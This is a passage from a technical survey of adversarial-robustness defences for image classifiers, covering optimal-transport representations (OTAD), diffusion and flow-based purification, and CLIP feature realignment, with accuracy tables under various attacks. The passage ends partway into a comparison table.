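In an example with L = 2, two neighbours lie on a line, one at 0 with representation 0 and the other at 1 with representation 1.5. If the potential is 0 at the first neighbour, it can be anything from 0.5625 to 0.9375 at the second. With the middle value, 0.75, a test image at 0.4 gets the representation 0.55. Moving the image by 0.1, to 0.5, changes its representation by 0.2, to 0.75, which is the largest change that L = 2 allows for a move of that size.

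The answer isn't unique, since other permitted potential values would give the image at 0.4 a representation anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. But the potential values depend only on the neighbours, so a deterministic solver returns the same values for every test image with the same neighbours.

If the second neighbour's representation were 2.5, the map would need a slope of 2.5 and the problem would have no solution. In such cases, OTAD raises L and lowers l, in steps of 0.2 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. The smoothness limit is therefore weaker for some test images than for others. If l starts at 0, the first reduction makes it negative, so the potential no longer has to be convex and its gradient may not be a transport map.

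### Why the guarantee is local

The limit L applies between two inputs only if they have the same neighbours and constants. A small perturbation can replace one neighbour with another. OTAD then solves a different problem, and nothing limits how far the new solution can be from the old one.

A transport map can't be expected to have a global guarantee, because the optimal map can be discontinuous when the target is in several separate pieces, as it is when classes are well separated. Nearby images on opposite sides of the border between two classes have to go to distant representations.

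The local guarantee applies when a perturbation leaves the ten nearest training images unchanged, which a builder can check. If the search uses L2 distance, a perturbation of length r changes the distance to each training image by at most r, so the ten neighbours stay the same as long as the eleventh-nearest image is more than 2r further away than the tenth. For r = 0.5, that gap would have to exceed 1, and it is likely to be much smaller in a dataset with 50,000 training images. Gai and colleagues measure OTAD's robustness with attacks instead of computing certified radii.

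Choosing L within a neighbourhood involves a trade-off. On MNIST, the original network had a local Lipschitz constant of about 5.6. When the settings brought OTAD's constant well below that, clean and robust accuracy were close, but clean accuracy fell because the smooth map couldn't capture the differences between classes. When the constant was too high, both accuracies fell. The best results came from setting L − l slightly below the original network's constant, which the builder can estimate before choosing L.

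### Transformers and CIP-net

A plain residual network has to keep the same number of dimensions from the pixels to the final representation, which makes it a poor classifier of complicated images. OTAD-T instead uses a vision transformer, which cuts a CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches, embeds each as a vector of 384 numbers, and keeps this size throughout its residual blocks. The transport map starts from these embeddings instead of the pixels.

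With representations this large, the convex integration problem takes a long time to solve. OTAD-T takes 1.96 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 11.2 seconds per ImageNet image, though the ImageNet time varies widely between images. Step 4 takes about 9.5 of the 11.2 seconds, while finding the neighbours takes about 0.02 seconds. These speeds also make thorough testing difficult, since a Square Attack with 5,000 queries would take about 2.7 hours for a single CIFAR-10 image.

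CIP-net replaces the solver with a six-block transformer. Its 21 input vectors represent the test image, its ten neighbours and the neighbours' ten representations. Training minimises the squared difference between the transformer's output and the solver's answer. The transformer reduces the time to 0.0046 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 seconds on ImageNet, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Training CIP-net still requires running the slow solver on many training images first to produce the answers it learns from.

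CIP-net doesn't inherit the limit L, because it only approximates the solver's answers. Attention, the operation at the core of a transformer, has no global Lipschitz constant, but Gai and colleagues derive a bound for inputs of limited size:

$$\frac{R\,w^4 s^2\,(1+\sqrt{N})}{\sqrt{D}} + w^2\sqrt{RN}$$

N is the number of input vectors, D is their dimension and R is the number of attention heads. The norm of the whole input is at most s, and the norm of each weight matrix is at most w. The CIFAR-10 version has N = 21 and D = 2,048. Assuming 8 heads and norms of 10, the bound for one attention layer is about a million, which is too large to certify a useful radius. Weight decay should still help, because smaller weights reduce the bound.

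The system also needs a lot of memory, because it has to store training images and their representations. On ImageNet, Gai and colleagues kept only a random subset of each class. The table shows the effect under L2 attacks at ε = 2. The gradient attack on the solver version is PGD with BPDA, which uses the original network's gradient in place of the solver's.

| Images kept per class | Memory | Clean, solver | PGD with BPDA, solver | Clean, CIP-net | AutoAttack, CIP-net |
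|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.2 GB | 78.8% | 68.1% | 78.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 12.3 GB | 78.0% | 67.6% | 77.4% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 8.6 GB | 68.4% | 56.2% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 6.3 GB | 24.2% | 21.8% | 23.6% | 0.1% |

Ten images per class give nearly the same clean accuracy as fifty and need a fifth of the memory. Below ten, accuracy drops sharply. With ten neighbours and only five images per class, at least half of the neighbours must come from wrong classes, so a smaller K might have helped.

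### Which parts of OTAD do the work

On CIFAR-10, OTAD-T's accuracy depends heavily on how it finds neighbours. With ten neighbours chosen by plain L2 distance, its clean accuracy was only 41.7%, because images that are close in L2 often show different things. Averaging the neighbours' representations instead gave 35.1%, so solving the convex integration problem added 6.6 points, compared with 1.3 points on MNIST (96.3% against 95.0%).

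Gai and colleagues solved the problem with a search network that learns to place images of the same class close together. When the search used a three-block residual network, clean accuracy rose to 91.2%, slightly above the vision transformer's 90.3%. Most of the accuracy must come from the learned search, because the rest of the method did poorly without it. They compared OTAD with averaging the neighbours' representations only when the neighbours were found by L2 search, not by the learned search. If averaging did as well as OTAD with the learned search, the convex integration problem would be contributing little.

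Another ablation changed what CIP-net learns to imitate. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5 in L2, it had 76.3% accuracy when it learned from the solver, 65.8% when it learned from the original transformer's representations, which have no smoothness limit, and 71.7% when it learned from a mixture of the two. Gai and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes primarily from convex integration. The solver's answers clearly help, but most of the accuracy remains without them, and it is still higher than the 63.0% of a network with PGD training for the same norm and ε. Either looking up neighbours is a strong defence by itself, or AutoAttack is poorly suited to attacking it.

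The evidence for residual connections is mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, OTAD had 56.1% accuracy under Square Attack with a residual network and 47.6% with a plain one. On MNIST, the plain network did slightly better, with 59.3% against 56.3%. If OTAD worked mainly because residual networks approximate transport maps, the plain network should have been less accurate on both datasets.

In experiments with artificial data, OTAD lost accuracy when neighbourhoods contained several classes. With moderately spread classes, the underlying network classified 99.0% of the test points correctly, while OTAD classified 78.7% correctly, and 35.4% under attack. With tightly clustered classes, all three figures were 100%. OTAD therefore suits data in which nearby points usually share a label. A set of gene measurements from mouse retina cells may be one such case. On that data, OTAD had 73.9% robust accuracy,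 compared with 67.9% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was also higher.

The gradient attacks on the solver version look weak. On MNIST at ε = 3, OTAD kept 94.7% accuracy under PGD with BPDA but only 41.6% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The gap was even larger for SOC+, whose accuracy fell from 94.9% to 26.1%. SOC+ is an ordinary differentiable network that PGD should have no special difficulty attacking, so the problem probably lay in the attack's settings as well as in OTAD's solver.

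### Attacking the neighbour search

An attacker who knows the whole system can bypass the convex integration problem and make the search network return the wrong neighbours. OTAD then computes a smooth representation from misleading data. Gai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a PGD attack that disrupts the search network's features. The table compares this attack with their other attacks, all at ε = 0.5 in L2. The AutoAttack scores are for CIP-net, and all other scores are for the solver.

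| Search network | Clean | PGD with BPDA | AutoAttack | Attack on the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-block residual network | 91.2% | 86.1% | 76.3% | 9.5% |
| Attention block | 60.6% | 59.0% | 31.3% | 49.6% |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 58.3% | – | – | 9.8% |
| One-block vision transformer | 49.3% | – | – | 35.8% |

With the residual search network, accuracy falls from 91.2% to 9.5%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The attention block is much more robust to this attack, but its clean accuracy is only 60.6%, and AutoAttack reduces the CIP-net version to 31.3%. The PGD-trained network in the same comparison has 89.7% clean accuracy and 63.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so neither version of OTAD is competitive when the attacker can choose the more effective attack.

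The large gap between 76.3% and 9.5% raises the question of whether AutoAttack's gradients reach the neighbour choice. Gai and colleagues describe the CIP-net version as differentiable, which is true of CIP-net itself, but choosing the ten nearest images still has no useful gradient. The search network affects the answer only through this choice, so standard backpropagation would give the attack no information about how to fool that network. An evaluator could replace the choice with a smooth approximation, but Gai and colleagues don't say whether they did. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, can exploit new neighbours that change the answer, but it would have to find them by random search.

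The AutoAttack score is too high, however the gradients were computed. The attack on the search used the same ε and found adversarial examples for most of the images that AutoAttack left correctly classified. It ran against the solver version, but CIP-net receives the same neighbours and should fail on them too. The 76.3% measures robustness against an attacker who mostly leaves the search alone, and 9.5% is the better estimate when the attacker knows everything. The ImageNet scores need the same caution, because the search there uses a standard pretrained vision transformer and nothing in its training suggests that it would resist a direct attack.

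A stronger test would attack both parts at once and use BPDA for the search. On the backward pass, each stored image would get a weight that decreases smoothly with its distance from the test image in the search network's features, so that the attack could use the gradient to bring the wrong neighbours closer. Running this attack on the CIP-net version, and on a control that averages the neighbours' representations, would also show how much the convex integration problem contributes.

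Gai and colleagues point out that the system is hard to attack if the search network is secret, and suggest using a more robust search network if it isn't. A more robust network would help, but it would have to recognise the class of an attacked image reliably, which is nearly the same problem that OTAD was supposed to solve. A 1-Lipschitz search network would at least make the local guarantee checkable. A perturbation of length r could then change each distance in the search by at most r, so the ten nearest neighbours would stay the same whenever the eleventh was more than 2r farther away than the tenth.

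## Purification: correcting the input before it is classified

Purification changes the test image and leaves the classifier alone, whereas OTAD recomputes the image's representation. A builder can therefore put a purifier in front of a classifier already in use without retraining it. Many purifiers are also trained only on clean images, so they aren't specific to attacks measured in one norm.

### The premise and the early purifiers

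Most purifiers assume that attacked images are improbable under the distribution of natural images. A generative model learns that distribution from clean images, so it can replace a suspect image with a similar, more probable one, which should be close to the original. However, the nearest probable image may belong to the wrong class, since the model's probabilities don't depend on labels. The generative model is also a neural network, so an attacker who knows it can look for changes that make it fail.

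*PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2018) was an early defence based on this premise. It uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and adjusts pixels slightly to make the image more probable under that model. Defense-GAN, from the same year, uses a generator that turns a vector of random numbers into an image. It searches for the vector whose image best matches the input, and classifies that image instead. This should remove the perturbation, because the generator can't produce it, but it also removes any real detail that the generator never learned.

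Neither approach resisted attacks well. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists PixelDefend with 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9% under BPDA with averaged gradients. Nie, Guo and colleagues also tested a search like Defense-GAN's, with a newer generator, on a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces. With this defence, the classifier's accuracy was 10.8% under attack at ε = 16.

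In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) revived the search with a better generator. They match the input in pixels and local structure, penalise vectors that don't look like Gaussian noise, and choose the label by a vote among several solutions. In support of the premise, they found that the features of generated images are about as close to those of clean images as clean images' features are to each other, while the features of attacked images are much further away. Attacks are designed to shift features, so this is weaker evidence about the images themselves.

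### How DiffPure works

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced, uses a diffusion model. Such a model trains on clean images with different amounts of Gaussian noise added, and learns to predict the noise. DiffPure then works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise). For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues use 0.1.
2. Shrink the input x<sub>a</sub> slightly and add Gaussian noise ε:

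$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon$$

3. Go back from t* to 0 in small steps. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Classify the resulting image.

With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels relative to the image. This is more than five times the attack's limit of 8.

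Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise steadily brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, as measured by the KL divergence. But the noise doesn't necessarily hide the attack. The unit from the start adds up 3,072 pixel values with weights of size 0.02. An attack with ε = 8 shifts its output by about 1.9, while noise with a standard deviation of 43 levels typically shifts it by only 0.19, because random changes mostly cancel. The attack is still clearly present in the noisy image, so the denoising has to remove it.

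A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean original x:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \text{terms that grow with } t^*$$

Here δ is the adversarial perturbation. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing. The bound therefore limits the damage to the image's content but doesn't show that purification removes any of the attack.

In its original evaluation, DiffPure was more robust than adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, it had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% robust accuracy for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. In another test, it kept 70.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, 70.9% under L2 attacks and 55.0% under attacks that slightly distort the image's geometry. A network trained on L∞ adversarial examples scored 49.0%, 19.2% and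 4.8% on the same attacks. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that purification is too slow for real-time use and that diffusion models are sensitive to colour changes.

### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves part of the attack in place, and too much destroys the content needed for classification. Collaert and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. The table gives the amount of noise in steps out of 1,000. The PGD attacker knows only the classifier, while an attacker using DiffHammer, a method by Wang and colleagues, knows the whole system.

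| Noise steps | Clean | PGD on the classifier only | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.51% | 91.09% | 17.83% |
| 80 | 91.61% | 90.42% | 35.25% |
| 100 | 89.97% | 89.00% | 39.74% |
| 130 | 86.95% | 86.46% | 41.76% |
| 150 | 85.14% | 84.72% | 41.74% |

More noise removes more of the PGD attack, since the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.4. But clean accuracy falls faster than the gap closes, so the least noise works best against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. Against DiffHammer, extra noise helps up to about 130 steps, so the right amount depends on what the attacker knows as well as on ε.

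*DiffAttack* (2023), which attacks the intermediate denoising steps as well as the final answer, also found that a moderate amount of noise works best. *NADD* (2026) argues that earlier purifiers add too little noise to withstand strong attacks, so it adds more. The first thing to check with this approach is accuracy on unattacked inputs.

### Guidance, likelihood and bridges

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), or GDMP, tries to preserve the image's content by also pulling the image towards a noised copy of the input at each denoising step. Collaert and colleagues ran it with 36 noise steps, repeated four times. Clean accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 90.0% for DiffPure, but accuracy under DiffHammer was 33.8%, compared with 40.6% for DiffPure. The noised copy contains the attack, so guidance may preserve part of the attack along with the content.

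Likelihood maximisation (LM) applies the low-probability premise most directly. Diffusion models don't give an image's probability in a convenient form, so LM uses the error in their noise predictions, which is usually smaller for images like those in the training data:

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t, t)\big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x} - x_a\|_\infty \le \eta$$

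Here x̂<sub>t</sub> is the candidate image with noise ε added, ε<sub>θ</sub> is the model's prediction of that noise, and η limits how far the candidate may move from the input. LM scored lowest, at 67.6%, among the purifiers that Collaert and colleagues compared against a PGD attacker unaware of the defence, and its accuracy on clean images was only 82.9%. They tested LM without the diffusion-based classifier that its designers combined it with, but the result still suggests that making an image more probable isn't enough to restore its class.

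*ADBM* addresses a mismatch in DiffPure. An ordinary diffusion model learns to get from noisy clean images to clean images, but a purifier has to start from noisy attacked ones. ADBM fine-tunes the model on a path, or bridge, between the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{r_t}{r_T}\,\delta, \qquad r_t = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

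The first two terms mix the clean image x<sub>0</sub> with noise in the usual way, in proportions set by ᾱ<sub>t</sub>. At t = T, where denoising starts, the perturbation δ is multiplied by √ᾱ<sub>T</sub>, so the attack is fully present. The ratio r<sub>t</sub>, which measures the noise relative to the image, falls to zero at t = 0, so the path ends at the clean image. During fine-tuning, a PGD attack on the purifier and classifier together produces δ. This makes the purifier depend on one classifier and one type of attack, a dependence that DiffPure avoids.

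Evaluations differ on whether ADBM outperforms DiffPure. In results compiled by Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025) in *DBLP*, ADBM scored 47.7% under L∞ attacks and DiffPure scored 42.2%. Under DiffHammer, ADBM scored 32.4% and DiffPure 40.6%. Collaert and colleagues ran ADBM without fresh noise during denoising, and their attacker used the same denoising steps as the defence. Against DiffPure, the attacker computed gradients through a coarser approximation with half as many steps. Both choices may have disadvantaged ADBM.

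DBLP, the method of Huang and colleagues, applies ADBM's bridge formula to a compressed version of the image. It trains a consistency model, which learns to go directly from any point on a denoising path to the clean image at its end, so it needs very few steps. Outlines extracted from several blurred copies of the input help preserve detail. Huang and colleagues report that DBLP takes about 0.2 seconds per image, compared with about 53 seconds for DiffPure.

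Reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.8% on clean images and 58.4% under L∞ attacks. On ImageNet, it is 78.0% on clean images and 74.8% under AutoAttack at ε = 4. A loss of 3.2 points is typical of purifiers tested against an attacker who doesn't know about them. The ImageNet comparison also mixes results from different attacks, so it can't be used to rank the methods. A convincing test would use exact gradients through the whole purifier except the edge detector, which needs BPDA because its thresholds have no useful gradient.

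### FlowPure's straight-line paths

FlowPure, the purifier that Collaert and colleagues developed, replaces denoising with transport. A network v<sub>θ</sub> learns a velocity for every image x and time t, and purification follows that velocity from t = 0 to t = 1. Training uses pairs of a starting image x<sub>0</sub> and a target x<sub>1</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

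The point x<sub>t</sub> moves from start to target in a straight line at constant speed, which is how mass moves in the Benamou–Brenier description of optimal transport. The network has to predict the line's direction and length from a single point on it. If lines from several pairs pass through the same point, the best prediction is the average of their velocities.

The deterministic variant uses attacked images as starting points and their clean originals as targets. The training attack is ten-step PGD on the classifier, with ε drawn at random between 0 and about 13 brightness levels. From the small values, the network learns to leave nearly clean images almost unchanged. Purification takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the current velocity to the image.

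Training doesn't optimise the pairing, but matching each attacked image with its original is probably optimal anyway. At ε = 8, an attack can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in L2. If all clean images are at least 3.5 apart, every attacked image is closest to its own original, so the optimal plan matches the two. Deterministic FlowPure therefore comes close to learning the optimal transport map from attacked to clean images, at least for the attacks in its training data.

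The Gaussian variant needs no attacked images. It uses a flow that learned to turn pure noise into clean images along straight lines:

1. Mix the input with noise in the proportions 0.85 to 0.15, which corresponds to t = 0.85 on the path from noise to image. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this is about as much noise as DiffPure adds.
2. Move back along the path by shrinking the image by a factor η and adding fresh noise of size σ. This makes the share of noise 1.5 times as large, so it rises from 0.15 to 0.225 in the first round.
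3. Follow the velocity forward to the next scheduled time, which is 0.865 in the first round.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until t = 1, after ten rounds, and classify the result.

For an image at time t that has to go back to time ηt, the size of the fresh noise is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\eta t)^2 - \eta^2(1-t)^2}$$

The first term under the root is the noise variance required at time ηt, and the second is the variance left after shrinking. In the first round, η is 0.912 and σ is 0.179.

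### FlowPure against unaware and adaptive attackers

Collaert and colleagues compared the purifiers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with the same type of classifier. In the last column, an image counts as a failure if any of ten submissions fools the system.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD on the classifier only | BPDA | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 71.74% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
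| GDMP | 92.41% | 91.48% | 73.23% | 33.78% | 14.90% |
| LM | 82.94% | 67.61% | 50.96% | 12.55% | 4.82% |
| ADBM | 91.93% | 89.08% | 65.25% | 32.35% | 13.15% |
| FlowPure, deterministic | 96.00% | 92.23% | 13.34% | 1.17% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 89.60% | 88.81% | 73.95% | 43.12% | 21.87% |

Deterministic FlowPure is the best of these methods against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than the 95.8% the classifier achieves alone. Its initial velocity can also be used to detect attacks, because the magnitude is higher for attacked images than for clean ones. This test separated PGD examples from clean images almost perfectly.

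This success depends on the attack resembling the one used in training. When the attacker still had no knowledge of the purifier, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 65.0%, and APGD with an L2 limit reduced it to 16.4%. A version trained on Carlini–Wagner examples kept 51.8% accuracy under the same L2 attack. DiffPure and Gaussian FlowPure stayed at about 89% under both attacks. On CIFAR-100, deterministic FlowPure did worse than DiffPure even under PGD, with 52.9% accuracy compared with DiffPure's average of 60.0%.

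The deterministic variant has almost no robustness against an attacker who knows the whole system. Gaussian FlowPure has the highest scores under DiffHammer, but its average lead over DiffPure is only 2.5 points. Each score comes from three runs on 512 images, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Its lead was larger when the two methods had similar clean accuracy. With less noise, Gaussian FlowPure had 91.2% clean accuracy and 40.4% under DiffHammer, while DiffPure had 91.6% and 35.3%. On CIFAR-100 at the default settings, the two were nearly equal, with 16.1% and 15.9%.

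FlowPure's lead on CIFAR-10 isn't clear evidence that straight paths help, because the two purifiers also use different network architectures and FlowPure adds noise by a new procedure. Running the same flow with only the initial noise would help show how much the paths contribute. The attacker also computed gradients through five FlowPure steps, while the defence took ten, so an attack that matched the defence more closely might lower the score further. Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the purifiers is viable in practice against an attacker with full gradient access.

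### Why randomness helps and a transport path alone does not

An attacker has to choose one perturbation before the purifier draws its noise. Suppose that every pixel's gradient has the same size in all draws but points one way in 60% of them and the other way in 40%. An attacker who knew the draw could use the full gradient at every pixel. The best single perturbation for all draws is on average only 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% as effective. Averaging gradients over more draws helps the attacker find that perturbation, but it can't raise the 20%, because the gradients still differ between draws.

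In an ablation by Nie and colleagues, adding fresh random noise at each denoising step raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.9% to 70.6% but slightly lowered clean accuracy. The diffusion model and the initial noise were the same in both cases.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, separated the effect of randomness from that of purification by giving the attacker the random numbers used in the defence. They tested one version of DiffPure that draws noise throughout the process and another that draws it only at the start. Knowing the initial noise let the attacker break the second version almost completely, while the first kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise from the denoising steps. In both versions, the perturbation could still cause misclassification after purification when the attacker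 knew all the noise.

Their plots of the loss show the same pattern. An adversarially trained network has a fairly flat loss around each image, so no small change raises it much. Around a purified image, the loss rises steeply in some directions, but those directions depend on the random draw. Lucas and colleagues had earlier found that DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with a fixed seed, which suggested that most of its robustness came from the denoising, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it did not.

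Deterministic FlowPure and the classifier together form one long differentiable network, so an attacker can run a gradient attack on both at once. The attacker then searches for images that are misclassified even after purification. FlowPure never trained on such images, because its training attacks targeted the classifier alone, and a transport map learned from one set of attacked images isn't guaranteed to correct others.

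Straight paths also don't limit how much the purifier can magnify a small change in its input, since even an optimal transport map can send nearby points far apart. Without a bound on the purifier's Lipschitz constant, an attacker can look for such points.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks on diffusion-based purification effectively target the diffusion model, not just the classifier. The attacker can steer the purifier's output, which refutes the claim that purifiers simply project attacked images back onto natural ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purification rarely restores the original input and more often smooths or redirects perturbations.

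One remedy, which Liu and colleagues apply to diffusion models, is to train the purifier on attacks against the combined system. They look for perturbations that fool the classifier after a single denoising step, rearrange their values to resemble Gaussian noise, and train the diffusion model to remove them. This made several purifiers more robust. *FMVP* (2026), a purifier for video, combines FlowPure's two ideas. It replaces a random part of each attacked frame with noise and learns straight paths from the mixture to the clean frame. The random mask creates uncertainty for the attacker, and the purifier still trains on real attacks.

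### How stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's score

Attacks on purifiers have improved faster than the purifiers. The table lists results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the first four under L∞ attacks at ε = 8.

| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, averaging 20 gradients per step | 71.3% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023 | PGD with gradients averaged over draws | 51.1% |
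| *ADBM*, 2024 | PGD with exact gradients, more steps and more draws | 45.8% |
| Collaert and colleagues, 2025 | DiffHammer | 40.6% |
| *TARO*, 2026 | DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | 0.0% |

The classifiers and diffusion models vary, so small differences mean little, but the overall decline is too large for this variation to explain. Nie and colleagues computed gradients by solving a second equation backwards in time, which saves memory but is less accurate than differentiating the actual denoising steps.

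BPDA is a particularly poor test here because it usually treats the purifier as an identity function when it computes gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that this is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the approximate gradient barely resembles the real one.

DiffHammer uses exact gradients but reduces the computation. For each random draw, it computes the gradient only as far back as the purified image. It then backpropagates a weighted average of these gradients through a single representative run of the purifier. This step uses most of the memory and time, so doing it once instead of once per draw greatly reduces both. Wang and colleagues report that the attack gets close to its best result in 10 to 30 iterations.

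The last row of the table belongs to a different threat model. *TARO* (2026) describes the attack from the DiffBreak project as making smooth, low-frequency changes and using a measure of perceived similarity instead of an L∞ or L2 limit. Noise with a standard deviation of 43 levels has a standard deviation of only about 5 when averaged over an 8-by-8 block, so a smooth change in brightness remains visible through it. The denoiser is then likely to treat the change as part of the picture and preserve it.

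*TARO*'s own purifier, which optimises the image with a diffusion model, was much more robust under this attack. It also resisted examples made against DiffPure, but this only tests transfer. An attack designed for the new purifier is still needed to confirm the result, since several earlier purifiers also looked strong at first.

### Replacing the image with a Wasserstein average

In *Barycentric Defense*, Subramanyam and Raj use transport without a generative model. They treat an image as a distribution of brightness over pixel positions and replace it with an average of slightly altered copies. The average is a Wasserstein barycentre, the image with the lowest total transport cost to the copies.

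A barycentre differs from an ordinary average because it moves brightness instead of fading it. If one copy has a bright dot at position 10 and another has it at position 14, averaging the pixels gives two dots at half brightness. The Wasserstein average, with squared distance as the cost, is a single dot at position 12. In *Barycentric Defense*, the copies q<sub>k</sub> are the input itself, rotations by 2 or 3 degrees and a shift by 3 pixels. The purified image p minimises

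$$\sum_{k} \beta_k\, W_\sigma(p, q_k) + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\|x - p\|^2$$

where W<sub>σ</sub> is the smoothed transport cost, the β<sub>k</sub> are equal weights and θ controls how close p stays to the input x. The cost of moving brightness is the number of rows plus the number of columns it crosses, and it can only move within a 7-by-7 window. A small θ makes the image blurry.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 94.8% accurate on clean images and 88.4% or 90.5% accurate on their barycentres, depending on the number of copies. The next table shows accuracy on attacked images.

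| Attack | Limit | Without defence | With barycentres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | L2, 0.5 | 0.06% | 83.07% |
| DeepFool | L∞, 8/255 | 1.81% | 78.11% |
| PGD | L2, 0.5 | 2.65% | 32.51% |
| PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 0% | 14.62% |
| AutoAttack | L∞, 8/255 | 0% | 10.15% |

The defence does well against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool because both search for the smallest change that causes an error. Their examples lie just across the decision boundary, so almost any small alteration can push them back. PGD moves examples as far into the wrong class as the perturbation limit allows, so slightly rearranging the brightness rarely corrects them. Under AutoAttack, the defended model is about as accurate as random guessing.

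All these attacks targeted the undefended classifier, so an attacker who knew of the barycentres could do at least as well. BPDA works best when the purified image stays close to the input, as it does here. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measures how much such knowledge weakens simple transformations used to defend AI agents that read web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know of the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

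### Realigning CLIP's features at test time

Some recent defences correct the representation instead of the pixels. CLIP compares image features with text features, which an attack on the image leaves intact, so a defence can use them as fixed reference points. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* does this with a method named COLA, which needs no training:

1. Make four altered copies of the image by cropping, flipping or resizing, and compute CLIP's features for all five versions.
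2. Have a language model write descriptions of each class, and compute features for 50 of them per class.
3. Find the 256 main directions of all the text features, and remove everything from the image features that lies outside them.
4. For each class, compute the transport cost between the five image features and the 50 text features. Matching two features costs one minus the cosine of the angle between them.
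5. Choose the class with the lowest transport cost.

The transport plan gives more weight to versions of the image on which CLIP is confident. (The printed formula does the opposite, so anyone who reimplements the method should reverse its sign.)

Under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 1, COLA raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 1.1% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The best earlier test-time defence in the comparison, which adds a counter-perturbation to the image, had 40.0% robust and 51.7% clean accuracy. At ε = 4, COLA's robust accuracy ranged from 6.9% to 43.8% on nine smaller datasets.

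The projection in step 3 probably contributes little. If z is the text feature of a class, x the clean image feature and δ the shift caused by the attack, CLIP's score for the class is

$$z \cdot (x + \delta) = z \cdot x + z \cdot \delta$$

Any part of δ at right angles to all the text features adds nothing to any score. The projection removes this part and keeps the part that changes the answer. It therefore can't change which class scores highest for a single version of the image, provided the text features lie within the 256 directions. The paper's ablation agrees fairly well with this, since the projection added about three points at most.

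Much of the gain seems to come from using several versions of the image. On a dataset of pet photographs, CLIP had 1.0% accuracy under attack, a simpler defence that combines predictions for transformed copies had 50.3%, and COLA had 77.2%. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, the figures were 14.7%, 67.6% and 75.3%. COLA's lead over the simpler defence could come from transport, from the richer descriptions or from both. Averaging the similarities between the same five image features and 50 descriptions, instead of using transport, would separate the two effects.

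The attacker in these experiments had CLIP's weights and gradients but didn't attack COLA itself. The paper leaves such adaptive attacks to future work. They look straightforward, because cropping, projection and the Sinkhorn algorithm all have usable gradients. The attacker could average gradients over random crops and directly raise the transport cost to the correct class. Until someone tries this, COLA's scores are comparable to those of a purifier tested against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

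*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (2026) similarly compares several views of the image with several text features per class and chooses the class with the lowest smoothed transport cost. *CLIPure* (2025) purifies CLIP's features instead of matching them. It describes attack and purification as two directions of a Schrödinger bridge, the most likely random path between two distributions, which is a dynamic form of entropy-smoothed transport. *ATAC* (2025) corrects image features using augmented copies and does test against adaptive attacks. It reports keeping some robustness under them, more than the other test-time defences it compares.

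## Choosing between a transport defence and purification

A builder who can retrain the classifier can use any of the defences described so far, but one who can't is mostly limited to purification. The table compares how much computation the main options need and how accurate they are, using results from the experiments on each.

| | Alignment training (SAT) | Distributional training | OTAD | Purification |
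|---|---|---|---|---|
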